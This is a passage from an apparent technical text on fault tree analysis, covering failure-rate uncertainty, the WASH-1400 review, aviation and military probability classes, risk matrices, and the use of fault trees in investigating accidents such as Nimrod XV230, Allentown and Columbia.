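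A generic database gives averages for a type of equipment. WASH-1400 put the chance that an emergency diesel generator fails to start at 3 in 100, with a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The analyst has to check that "failure" and "component" mean the same thing in the database as in the fault tree. A pump's failure rate may or may not include failures of its power supply, and a valve that won't open is a different problem from one that won't close. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a review of WASH-1400 that the commission had ordered, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) asked whether failure rates from ordinary industry apply to the extreme conditions of a reactor accident.

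For human error, analysts use tables that give the probability of a mistake for each action, and choose the listed action closest to the one in the tree. Often nothing fits well, and an expert has to adjust the figure or supply a new one. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise starting with high error probabilities and refining only those that affect the result. An equipment failure rate may already include failures that people caused, so adding a separate human error event could count them twice. But a mistake that can disable several components always needs its own event, with the same name wherever it appears. Analysts can also easily overlook harmful actions by operators that are not in any procedure.

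When there is too little data, analysts rely on expert judgement for a numerical probability or, in some industries, a named band such as "remote". Lewis and colleagues defended this practice by citing horse racing, where the final odds are only opinions but agree remarkably well with the results over many races. Handicappers, however, have many past races to learn from. The group thought the engineers' opinions in WASH-1400 were reasonable for individual steps of a familiar kind, but urged extra caution where nobody had any experience, as with the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel.

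### Carrying uncertainty to the top

The simplest way to see how much a doubtful number matters is to change it and recalculate. Doubling K2's failure probability raises the pressure tank's total from 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, while doubling the pressure switch's raises the total by only 0.05%, so better data on the switch would be of little use.

To vary all the inputs together, the analyst gives each a range of possible values, usually a lognormal distribution. This treats a true value three times higher than the median as just as likely as one three times lower. An "error factor" sets the width of the range. The true rate has a 5% chance of falling below the median divided by the error factor, and a 5% chance of exceeding the median multiplied by it. The Shuttle's burst disk has a median leakage rate of 6.6 per million hours and an error factor of 15, so the range runs from 0.4 to 99 per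 million hours. The rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour is the mean, which is nearly four times the median because a few very high values pull it up.

A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the top event's probability, and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. Leaving out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the results gives a 90% range for that probability.

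If two identical valves in the tree take their failure rate from the same database, Stamatelatos and colleagues want the computer to draw one value and use it for both, because an error in the database affects both. When the valves back each other up and the error factor is 10, the mean probability that both fail is about seven times higher than with separate draws, even if the failures themselves are independent.

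None of this accounts for a cause missing from the tree, because that cause has a probability of zero in all 10,000 calculations. Students who leave K2 out of the pressure tank's tree get a total of 5 × 10⁻⁶, almost all of it from T. If they give T an error factor of 3, the 90% range runs from about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The full tree gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the upper limit. More simulation would estimate the students' range more precisely but would still leave out K2.

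Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible in principle to make a tree complete in the mathematical sense, but they thought an analyst could give reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. One member of the group, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, was more sceptical. He doubted that the method could give high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than operating experience alone could show. At the time, that experience consisted of several hundred reactor-years without a core melt.

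The group also noted that some events fit badly into a diagram where everything either happens or doesn't. A valve may leak rather than being fully open or shut, and fires vary in severity and in how quickly somebody puts them out. An analyst can split "fire" into several events, but has to choose the boundaries between them.

### The dispute over WASH-1400

All these difficulties arose in WASH-1400. According to Wellock, when the Atomic Energy Commission was considering the study, staff member Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent. Yet the press release for the final version in 1975 put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at one in five billion per year. Critics objected to the calculations and to how the study team had handled comments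 on its draft. In 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall had expressed misgivings, particularly about the executive summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study.

Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the accident probabilities in WASH-1400 were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, an inability to quantify common-cause failures, and questionable statistics. WASH-1400 gave its result an uncertainty of a factor of five. The group thought this was too small but did not have time to work out a better figure.

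Their harshest criticism concerned the control rods that shut down a boiling-water reactor in an emergency. The study team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would fail to go in. A single rod fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁴, so if the rods are independent, the answer is 10⁻¹². If 1% of single failures also affect the other rods, as in a beta-factor model with β at 0.01, it is 10⁻⁶. The team took these as lower and upper bounds and used the square root of their product, 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher, and no evidence favoured one kind of average over the other. The group wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". They would have preferred sensible bounds and no single figure.

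The commission's safety staff had meanwhile made a rougher estimate from experience. A test at an American-designed reactor in Germany had found the shutdown system not working. One failure in 659 reactor-years gives a rate of about 0.0015 per year. With monthly tests, such a failure would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so λT/2 gives a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ that the system fails when the reactor needs it. This was four to five times WASH-1400's estimate. A single failure is weak evidence for a rate, but readers can see how the staff got the number.

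Other flaws made the error bounds too narrow. The team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100, without estimating how much uncertainty this added. The boiling-water reactor it examined had an automatic pump shutdown that cut the risk from one type of accident by a factor of ten, but many reactors at the time lacked this feature. The review group was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed.

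Some of the team's mistakes overstated the danger of reactors. The team did not account for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It also "smoothed" its results by adding to each category of radioactive release 10% of the probability of the neighbouring categories, which raised the estimate of overall risk. The group called this "plain wrong" and remarked that there would have been an outcry if the smoothing had lowered the estimate.

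The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the findings in a policy statement of 18 January. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable. It continued to support wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. Its staff could still use the study's numbers to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for a decision. This was a reasonable compromise, since an error that affects two designs equally does not change how they rank on safety.

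The industry disputed the size of the problem more than its existence. The journal article *WASH-1400* (1981) cites a report from the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, which conceded that the bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly" so. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which tends to support the review group's main point. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an edition of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen, who had directed the study, agreed as well.

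Later studies dealt with several of the complaints. In April 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft successor to WASH-1400 covering five plants and asked for a peer review of its methods and conclusions before relying on them. The beta-factor model had become the most widely used model for common causes by the time of NASA's 2002 handbook. It still needs a parameter whose value is uncertain, but anyone can see the value used and try another. During the 1990s every American nuclear plant submitted its own risk assessment, so regulators no longer had to use two reactors to represent a hundred.

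## Using named probability classes when numbers are uncertain

Aircraft regulators allow for uncertain estimates by sorting failures into named probability classes, such as "remote" and "extremely improbable". Most classes span a hundredfold range of frequency, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three often still falls in the right one. The classes describe how often a failure is expected to happen, whereas investigators use "likely" in an accident report to express how strongly they believe something about a past event.

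### The scale for large aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners and other large aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular with the number AC 25.1309-1B, pairs each class with the most severe kind of failure that may fall into it:

| Class | Expected occurrence | Average probability per flight hour | Most severe failure allowed |
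|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | At least once in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort |
| Remote | Several times in the life of a number of aircraft | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries |
| Extremely remote | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew |
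| Extremely improbable | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ or less | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft |

The regulation defines the classes only in words. The numbers come from the circular, which is not binding, and the FAA calls them guidelines.

A manufacturer lists the ways each aircraft function can fail and rates how severe the effects would be. The severity determines which probability class the failure must meet, and a fault tree is one way to show that it does. Because failure rates are seldom precise, the limits are "on the order of" the figures in the table. For the two rarest classes, a result up to three times the limit can pass, so a catastrophic failure calculated at 3 × 10⁻⁹ may be acceptable.

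Some requirements don't depend on the calculation. No single failure, however rare, may cause a catastrophe, so an aircraft could not have a part like relay K2 in the pressure tank example even if the relay stuck only once in a trillion hours. The main way round this rule is for the manufacturer to convince the FAA, without using probabilities, that the failure would not happen. A result below 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. Nuclear analysts have tables of human error probabilities, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics. For software design mistakes, it sets levels of rigor that the developer's work must meet.

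### Where one in a billion came from

The limit for catastrophic failures goes back to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, Britain's aviation authority reasoned as follows:

- Severe accidents of all kinds happen about once in a million flight hours (10⁻⁶).
- Aircraft systems cause roughly 10% of them, which leaves 10⁻⁷ for all systems together.
- If an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures, each one may have a hundredth of that, or 10⁻⁹.

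The Concorde standard stopped at the second step. Checking the total by analysing every hazard proved onerous, so the authority divided the total equally and put the result into its general requirements. The FAA adopted the scale in 1982.

The figure of 100 is a round-number assumption. An aircraft with 500 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have five times the 10⁻⁷ budget. If 1,000 aircraft each fly for 60,000 hours, the expected number of occurrences of any one condition at the limit is 0.06, which fits the description "not anticipated", but the expected total for 100 such conditions is six.

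The FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That safety record is good evidence for the rules as a whole, including the ban on catastrophic single failures. But it is weak evidence on whether 10⁻⁹ is the right number, because a fleet with 60 million flight hours is much too small to test that number for any one failure.

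### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

An average over the fleet can hide a few aircraft in serious danger. If a latent failure has disabled a backup on one aircraft, that aircraft may fly for months one failure away from a catastrophe. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) told designers to allow for further failures, detected or latent, unless their combination with the first was extremely improbable. A manufacturer could therefore leave a latent failure undetected for a long time if the second failure needed to cause a catastrophe was rare enough.

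The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect in September of that year, deals with this directly. Where practical, manufacturers must eliminate any latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. Otherwise they must minimise the time it can stay hidden. They are exempt if the system would meet its targets even with the latent failure already present. Stricter conditions apply when two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight:

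- Adding further fault tolerance must be impractical.
- Once the latent failure has happened, the chance of a catastrophe from the remaining failures must be "remote", or about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour at most.
- For each active failure, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The 10⁻⁹ limit still applies, so if the latent failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the rate of the active failure can be no more than about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

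The circular includes a fault tree with seven minimal cut sets for flights of two and a half hours. Their probabilities add up to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which meets the overall target, but three of the seven fail the new tests. In one of these, a part with a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour goes 1,000 hours between checks, so the probability that it has failed unnoticed reaches 4 in 1,000. The circular uses λT, the probability just before the check, instead of the average, λT/2. Checking the part every 250 hours would solve the problem.

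More frequent checks would not help with the other two failure combinations, because the test assumes that the latent failure they share has already happened. Either of two active failures would then cause the catastrophe. These have rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 3 × 10⁻⁵ together. To reduce that rate, the designer needs more reliable parts or a different layout.

The FAA originally proposed the 1-in-1,000 limit for every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even where an accident needed four or five failures. The FAA moved the general limit to the circular, as one acceptable way to comply, and kept it binding only for pairs of failures. The rule also requires manufacturers to list as airworthiness limitations the inspections that their safety assessments depend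 on. European regulators had introduced similar criteria for latent failures in 2020.

### The same words on other scales

The US military uses a scale of its own. In the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, the standard for system safety, severity and probability together give a level of risk:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
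| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard recommends using frequency data where they exist and verbal descriptions where they don't. "Improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. A sixth probability level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist, and a programme cannot reach it through training or warnings.

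Engineers often attach numerical bands to the military standard's other levels too, such as 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ for "remote" and 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ for "probable". These are probabilities over the life of an item, whereas the FAA's are per flight hour. A failure with a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour has about a 6% chance of happening in an aircraft's life of 60,000 flight hours, so it is "remote" on the FAA's scale and "probable" on the military one. The bands also fit the standard's own wording poorly, because it describes a "probable" mishap as one that will occur several times in the life of an item.

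The severity terms differ as well. The Department of Defense classes one death or a loss of $10 million as catastrophic, while the FAA may class the death of a single passenger as hazardous. Labels can differ even within the military. A U.S. Air Force supplement of May 2026 equates a "serious" risk under the standard with a "medium" one in the matrix of its Arnold Engineering Development Complex.

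The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, has a safety management scale for airlines, airports and air traffic services. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) numbers the probability classes from 5 ("frequent") to 1 ("extremely improbable") and describes them in words, without frequencies. Severity runs from A (catastrophic) to E, so an improbable catastrophe is 2A. ICAO guidance calls this kind of model "simplistic" but notes that it is widely used. It suits an airport that has no failure rates for its hazards. To use the classes in a fault tree, however, an analyst would first have to assign frequencies to them.

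### Passing classes through gates

With numerical limits, the calculation is simple. Suppose a hazardous failure happens if A and B both occur, or if C does, on a one-hour flight that starts with everything working:

- A is remote: 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵
- B is probable: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³
- C is extremely remote: 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷
- A and B, if independent: 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸
- The top event: about 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

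For the AND gate, the analyst multiplies the two lower limits together and the two upper limits together. The resulting range spans a factor of 10,000 and covers parts of two classes. For the OR gate, the analyst adds the limits, and C accounts for most of the total. The highest possible value is just above 10⁻⁷, within the FAA's allowance for a hazardous failure, so the design passes without an exact probability.

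This depends on A and B being independent. If they might share a cause whose frequency is unknown, the only safe upper limit for both occurring together is the rarer event's limit, 10⁻⁵. The top event could then be a hundred times more frequent than allowed.

### Scores and risk matrices

Many organisations give each probability and severity class a score and multiply the two. The scores only rank the classes, which need not be equally spaced. On a severity scale of 1 to 5, an improbable catastrophe scores 2 × 5 = 10 and a remote hazardous event scores 3 × 4 = 12, so the hazardous event seems worse. If a catastrophe counted as 10 instead of 5, the severity classes would stay in the same order, but the improbable catastrophe would score 20 and rank above the hazardous event.

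Multiplying class numbers is also wrong for an AND gate, because the result has no meaning as a probability. Each step on the FAA's scale is a factor of 100, so the analyst has to multiply the probabilities themselves, which means adding their exponents.

A matrix without scores avoids this arithmetic but can still rank risks in the wrong order. For example, two mishaps that would cause only financial loss could both be "remote" on the military bands. The first would cost $10 million and has a probability of 2 in a million, so its expected loss is $20. The second would cost $9 million and has a probability of 9 in 10,000, so its expected loss is $8,100. The military matrix rates the first "serious" and the second "medium", although the second's expected loss is about 400 times as large.

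An analyst can also lower a rating by dividing a hazard into smaller ones. If ten separate faults could each cause a fatal accident with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, each is "improbable" and its risk "medium". Under a single OR gate they add up to 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is "remote", and the risk becomes "serious", although the system has not changed. A fault tree helps because it shows which entries in a hazard list lead to the same accident.

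Louis Anthony Cox examined these problems mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a matrix can be worse than useless when severe events tend to be rare, as they usually are. In one of his examples, probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each at 0.5, and the two add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with values of 0.4 and 0.35 is rated low because both are below 0.5, and its expected loss is 0.14. A hazard with values of 0.7 and 0.05 is rated medium because one is above 0.5, but its expected loss is only 0.035. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

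This is an extreme case, and a matrix can still separate a frequent catastrophe from a rare nuisance, but it is a poor tool for deciding which of two moderate risks to spend money on.

### Fuzzy fault trees

Hideo Tanaka and colleagues proposed another way to handle vague judgements in *Fault-Tree Analysis by Fuzzy Probability* (1983). In a fuzzy fault tree, each basic event has a range of possible values, each with a degree of plausibility between 0 and 1. The simplest form is a triangle with a lowest, a most plausible and a highest value. For Bell's water heater, an expert might give these estimates:

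- The controls leave the burner on during the year: 0.05, 0.10, 0.20
- The relief valve has seized: 0.01, 0.04, 0.10
- Both, by multiplication: 0.0005, 0.004, 0.02

To compare this with a target, the analyst usually converts it back into a single number. One option is the most plausible value, 0.004, or one burst in 250 years. Another is the average of the three values, about 0.008, or one burst in 120 years. This average is the centre of the triangle, which analysts often use as an approximation because the true shape has only slightly curved sides. Analysts use both methods, and the expert's estimates give no reason to prefer either.

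The lowest and highest results are the same as those from multiplying plain intervals. What the fuzzy method adds is the shape in between, and that is largely the analyst's choice. The main objection to the method is that it makes judgement look like measurement. Many studies start with words such as "low", convert them into scores, and then apply a formula that Takehisa Onisawa published in the 1980s:

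probability = 10⁻ᴷ, where K = 2.301 × ∛((1 − score) / score)

Scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.005, 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. An expert who hesitates between "low" and "very low" could easily move the score between 0.1 and 0.2, which changes the probability by a factor of almost 14. The result may therefore not be reliable to the nearest factor of ten, even though the constant in the formula has four digits.

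Fuzzy numbers at least keep the expert's uncertainty visible until the last step. They would be more useful if analysts reported the whole range instead of the single figure.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that it was acceptably safe. BAE Systems had prepared most of it between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

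*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's report for the government, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling, or leaked from a coupling or pipe, and ignited on a hot-air duct in a compartment beside a fuel tank. A fault tree would show this as an AND gate with two inputs, escaped fuel and an exposed hot surface. The duct carried hot air in normal use, so a gap in its insulation was enough to meet the second condition.

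The safety case did include this hazard, as H73, and rated the chance of a fuel leak as "improbable", defined as a remote likelihood of occurring in just one aircraft during its operational life. The RAF's board of inquiry found that the fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year. Many of those leaks would have been nowhere near a hot duct, but the rating was still wrong by far more than the width of any probability class. Anyone who compared the rating with the maintenance records could have seen the error.

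BAE Systems had left H73 open for further work. The project team then classed the outstanding hazards itself, on what Haddon-Cave called a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis", and rated the fire risk "tolerable". On the American military matrix, a catastrophic hazard is a medium risk if its probability is classed as "improbable" and a high risk if it is classed as "occasional", so the choice of frequency class can decide whether anybody has to act.

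Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had presented the work as complete without telling its customer that about 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% had no classification. QinetiQ had not checked it properly. He found that all three organisations had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He recommended that safety cases be shorter, be written with help from the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and be renamed "risk cases".

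## Working back from an accident to its possible causes

Once the Nimrod had exploded, any earlier estimate of the fire's probability no longer mattered to the investigators, because the top event had happened and its probability was 1. After an accident, every branch of a fault tree becomes a hypothesis that evidence from wreckage, recordings and witnesses can strengthen, weaken or rule out.

The work goes roughly as follows:

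1. Word the top event as narrowly as the known facts allow. "The tank burst while the pump was running" is better than "the tank burst" if a witness heard the pump, but not if somebody is guessing.
2. Draw the tree, or take the designers' tree and add what they left out, before deciding which branch looks right.
3. Enter the established facts as house events. The analyst switches a house event on (probability 1) or off (probability 0) instead of estimating how likely it is.
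4. For each remaining basic event, work out what trace it would have left, and look for that trace.
5. Close the events that the evidence excludes, and write down the reason.
6. Carry the result upwards. The event above an AND gate closes as soon as the evidence excludes one input, while the event above an OR gate stays open until the evidence excludes them all.
7. If no route to the top event survives, look for a missing branch. If several survive, collect more evidence or report them all.

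Investigators usually go through this loop more than once. The European Safety, Reliability and Data Association (ESReDA) is a group of companies and research bodies. Its *Guidelines for Safety Investigations of Accidents* (2009) allow a team to leave more than one scenario open, in the hope that a similar accident will later show which is right, or to call the investigation inconclusive. They also warn against preconceived expectations, tunnel vision and groupthink. A fault tree gives some protection here, because a branch that few investigators favour stays in the diagram until somebody gives a reason for ruling it out.

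What remains resembles a "cause tree", a type of diagram that the French safety institute INRS developed in the early 1970s to describe a single accident. *Cause tree*, an entry in the French technical encyclopedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur, points out that a complete fault tree of the system would have to include the accident's cause tree.

### The probability of each cause

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause once its effect has happened. For a minimal cut set M:

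P(M given the top event) = P(top event given M) × P(M) / P(top event)

A cut set always produces the top event, so P(top event given M) is 1, which leaves:

P(M given the top event) = P(M) / P(top event)

For the pressure tank, a stuck relay K2 accounts for 86% of the forecast risk of rupture, so after a rupture the probability that K2 stuck is 86%.

Evidence E changes the probabilities according to how well each cut set predicts it:

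P(M given the top event and E) = P(E given M) × P(M) / sum of P(E given Mᵢ) × P(Mᵢ) over all the cut sets

Vesely and colleagues note that Bayes' rule requires the listed causes to be mutually exclusive and the list to be complete. Cut sets don't quite meet the first condition, since the timer relay and K1 could both fail along with the pressure switch. This is so rare that it hardly affects the result, but completeness is a much bigger problem.

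Suppose that investigators examine K2 first and find its contacts intact and free to move, then test the tank's metal and find it sound. If both tests are perfectly reliable, the probabilities change as follows:

| Minimal cut set | After the rupture | K2 found intact | Tank metal also sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 (relay sticks) | 85.7% | 0 | 0 |
| T (tank is weak) | 14.3% | 99.7% | 0 |
| S·R (pressure switch and timer relay) | 0.03% | 0.20% | 62.5% |
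| S·S1 (pressure switch and start button) | 0.01% | 0.06% | 18.75% |
| S·K1 (pressure switch and relay K1) | 0.01% | 0.06% | 18.75% |

The tests give no direct evidence about the three pairs, whose probabilities stay in the same proportion to one another throughout. The pairs become more probable only because the other possible causes are ruled out. By the end, the probability that the pressure switch was stuck has risen from 1 in 2,000 to certainty without anyone examining the switch.

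An established fact can change the ranking just as much. If the maintenance log shows that somebody had disabled the timer before the accident, the analyst sets R to true as a house event. A pressure switch failure, which has a probability of 10⁻⁴, is then enough to cause a rupture. Before anyone tests the wreckage, the switch is the most likely cause at 74%, ahead of K2 at 22% and the tank at 4%.

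Real tests are less reliable than the table assumes. The force of the burst might have shaken K2's stuck contacts loose. Suppose this happens in one case in ten. Finding the contacts free then reduces the probability that K2 was the cause only to 37%, with the tank at 62%. When the tank's metal proves sound, K2 rises to 99.5%. K2 is still almost certainly the cause, even though the investigators found it in working order, because the remaining alternatives require two rare failures at once. The pressure switch becomes the better explanation only if the chance of the contacts shaking loose is below about 1 in 1,900. An investigator therefore needs much stronger evidence to rule out a branch with a high prior probability than an unlikely one.

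### The danger of elimination

The probabilities in each column of the table add up to 100% because the formula divides by the total for the causes still on the list. They would add up to 100% even if the true cause had never been listed.

The students who leave K2 out of the pressure tank's tree would misjudge the cause of an accident, because omitting a cause has the same effect as ruling it out. Before examining anything, they would be 99.7% sure that the tank was weak, whereas the full tree gives a probability of 14%. If they then found that the metal was sound, they would be certain that the pressure switch had failed, although the probability, with K2 still unexamined, is about 1 in 1,900.

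If the investigators found that the switch works, they would know that a branch is missing, as they would with a working relief valve on the water heater. But the accident may have destroyed the last part that could have caused it, or the team may stop work because only one possible cause remains. The investigators of the fuel tank explosion on TWA Flight 800 had a similar difficulty because they could not be certain what had ignited the vapour.

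As a precaution, investigators can add a branch for "some other cause" and give it a small probability, perhaps one in a million for the pressure tank. After the rupture, this branch accounts for only 3% of the total probability. Its share rises to 98% once reliable tests have cleared K2 and the tank metal, so the team should look for other causes before blaming the switch. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, but leaving the branch out assumes that the probability is zero.

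Direct evidence is a better safeguard. If the team finds the pressure switch stuck, the probability of an unknown cause drops from 98% to below 1%, because a switch would seldom be stuck by coincidence. This assumes that the rupture itself did not jam the switch. If a burst tank jams its switch one time in a hundred, the probability of an unknown cause is still nearly 40%. Metallurgists may be able to reduce this uncertainty by working out whether the switch was damaged before or after the burst.

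### True, false or unknown

In a court case, the experts may not agree on any probabilities. Vestrucci (2013), in *On the "post-dictive use" of the fault tree method for accident investigation*, describes how the judge and the parties each appoint experts, and how the parties' experts often reach opposite conclusions that favour their own side. His method replaces the frequencies of a normal fault tree with labels, marking each basic event "true", "false" or "unknown" according to the evidence. The branches that remain are the possible causes.

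On the pressure tank, suppose the experts agree that K2 worked, the tank was sound and the pressure switch had stuck. The tree then shrinks to:

Top event = S1 + K1 + R

At least one of the start button, relay K1 and the timer relay must also have failed. If one side's expert blames the button and the other side's expert blames the timer relay, the judge can see where they disagree and order a test.

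With these labels, the court can avoid an argument over failure rates, but it has no way to rank the unknowns. "False" is also a strong label for a relay that might have shaken loose. Vestrucci intends the method mainly to help the judge's experts narrow down what is uncertain, and it seems better suited to that than to identifying a single cause.

A quarry accident in the Lazio region of Italy shows how much an investigation's findings depend on the standard for judging a possible cause false. In 2017 workers were moving a radio-controlled stone-sorting machine, with conveyor arms up to 12 metres long, under a 132,000-volt power line that hung about 7 metres above the ground at its lowest point. The machine came too close to the line, and current arced through the air. In *A Novel Fault Tree Analysis Approach to Investigate Uncommon Accidents in Quarries*, Lippiello, Alfaro Degan and Pinzari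 (2018) divided the possible causes into material, human and organisational ones and required documentary evidence for keeping or discarding each.

They discarded the material causes because nothing suggested that the machine had responded badly to its controls, the electricity company had apparently recorded no malfunction, and the weather had not been extraordinary. This left human error and faulty procedures. The conclusion is plausible because raised arms were bound to reach the line. But the evidence against a power line fault was a lack of reports, which is good evidence only if the company would have noticed and recorded a fault.

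### The Allentown gas explosion

Human decisions are harder to rule out as causes than relay faults. On 9 June 1994 gas exploded in Gross Towers, a retirement home in Allentown, Pennsylvania, and killed one person. A crew removing a buried fuel tank had uncovered a gas pipe and left it exposed for about two weeks. The pipe separated at a coupling, and gas flowed underground into the building. Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, used a series of fault trees in *Modelling Notations* to reconstruct the accident from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report.

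His simplest tree has four basic events, all of them necessary for the explosion:

- The digging loosened the soil that held the pipe in place.
- The digging put too much force on the pipe.
- The gas company's procedures did not require it to review unusual excavations near its pipes.
- City fire inspectors who saw the damaged pipe on 23 May did not tell the gas company.

The four events form a single minimal cut set, so removing any one of them would have prevented the explosion. The NTSB said that a warning from the inspectors would have prevented it, because it believed the gas company would then have made the pipe safe. Johnson calls this an extremely strong assumption and asks how confident anyone can be that an intervention would have worked. He suggests studying how gas companies respond when inspectors do call. If such calls have often failed to prevent explosions, the tree needs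 to be redrawn.

In a more detailed tree, he represents the inspectors' conduct as two house events: they did not report the damage, and they relied on the foreman's opinion that the pipe was safe. Both are switched on because both happened. An analyst can switch them off to explore what might have happened otherwise. This helps trace consequences, but it cannot settle Johnson's doubt. If the inspectors' failure to report is an input to an AND gate, switching it off removes the explosion from the diagram because whoever drew the gate had already assumed that a warning would work. Formal counterfactual tests address this assumption more directly.

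Johnson also uses OR gates where the investigation had not settled a question. A naked flame or an arc from an electrical appliance could have ignited the gas, so both go under an OR gate. Another OR gate covers the foreman's failure to see the danger of the exposed pipe. He had no training in the federal excavation standards, and he believed the pipe was welded throughout, although it had couplings that could pull apart.

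These two gates represent different kinds of uncertainty. Either ignition source would have been enough, but the investigators did not know which one was present. In the foreman's case, they did not know how the two factors worked together. Johnson accepts that later discussion might remove the mistaken belief from the tree or show that both factors were necessary, which would turn the OR gate into an AND gate. He would want a careful justification for that, because it would imply that training alone could have prevented the accident, and past investigations have shown that this is a risky assumption. Vestrucci's "unknown" label would suit the ignition sources. For the foreman, it would be clearer to draw two trees, one with an OR gate and one with an AND gate, since an ordinary OR gate means that either factor was sufficient.

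Johnson suggests analysts could also put probabilities on such events and simulate the accident many times. For example, if a crew has a 50% chance of noticing the couplings, better training and site plans might raise it to 80% or 90%. The figures would have to come from tests on other crews, who would know they were being watched.

A fault tree had one practical advantage over a timeline at Allentown, because it could include an event whose time was unknown. The foreman tried to call the emergency services on his mobile phone but could not get a signal, and nobody could establish when. In the tree, the call can go under the failed emergency response.

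### The *Columbia* fault trees

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning from orbit, and all seven astronauts died. NASA's investigators divided the possible causes among seven teams. Six each drew a fault tree for one major part of the shuttle, and the seventh looked for failures that involved two or more parts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives these totals, with the elements still open at publication graded by how likely they were to have contributed:

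| Branch | Elements | Open, likely | Open, possible | Open, unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiter | 234 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Main engines | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solid rocket motors | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solid rocket boosters | 88 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| External fuel tank | 883 | 6 | 0 | 135 |
| Payload | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combinations of parts | 295 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1,560 | 10 | 12 | 146 |

The tree had two explanations at the top. Either structural damage had made the orbiter uncontrollable, or its flight control system had turned it to an angle it was not built to withstand. Telemetry strongly suggested that the control system had worked, so the teams spent most of their time on structural damage.

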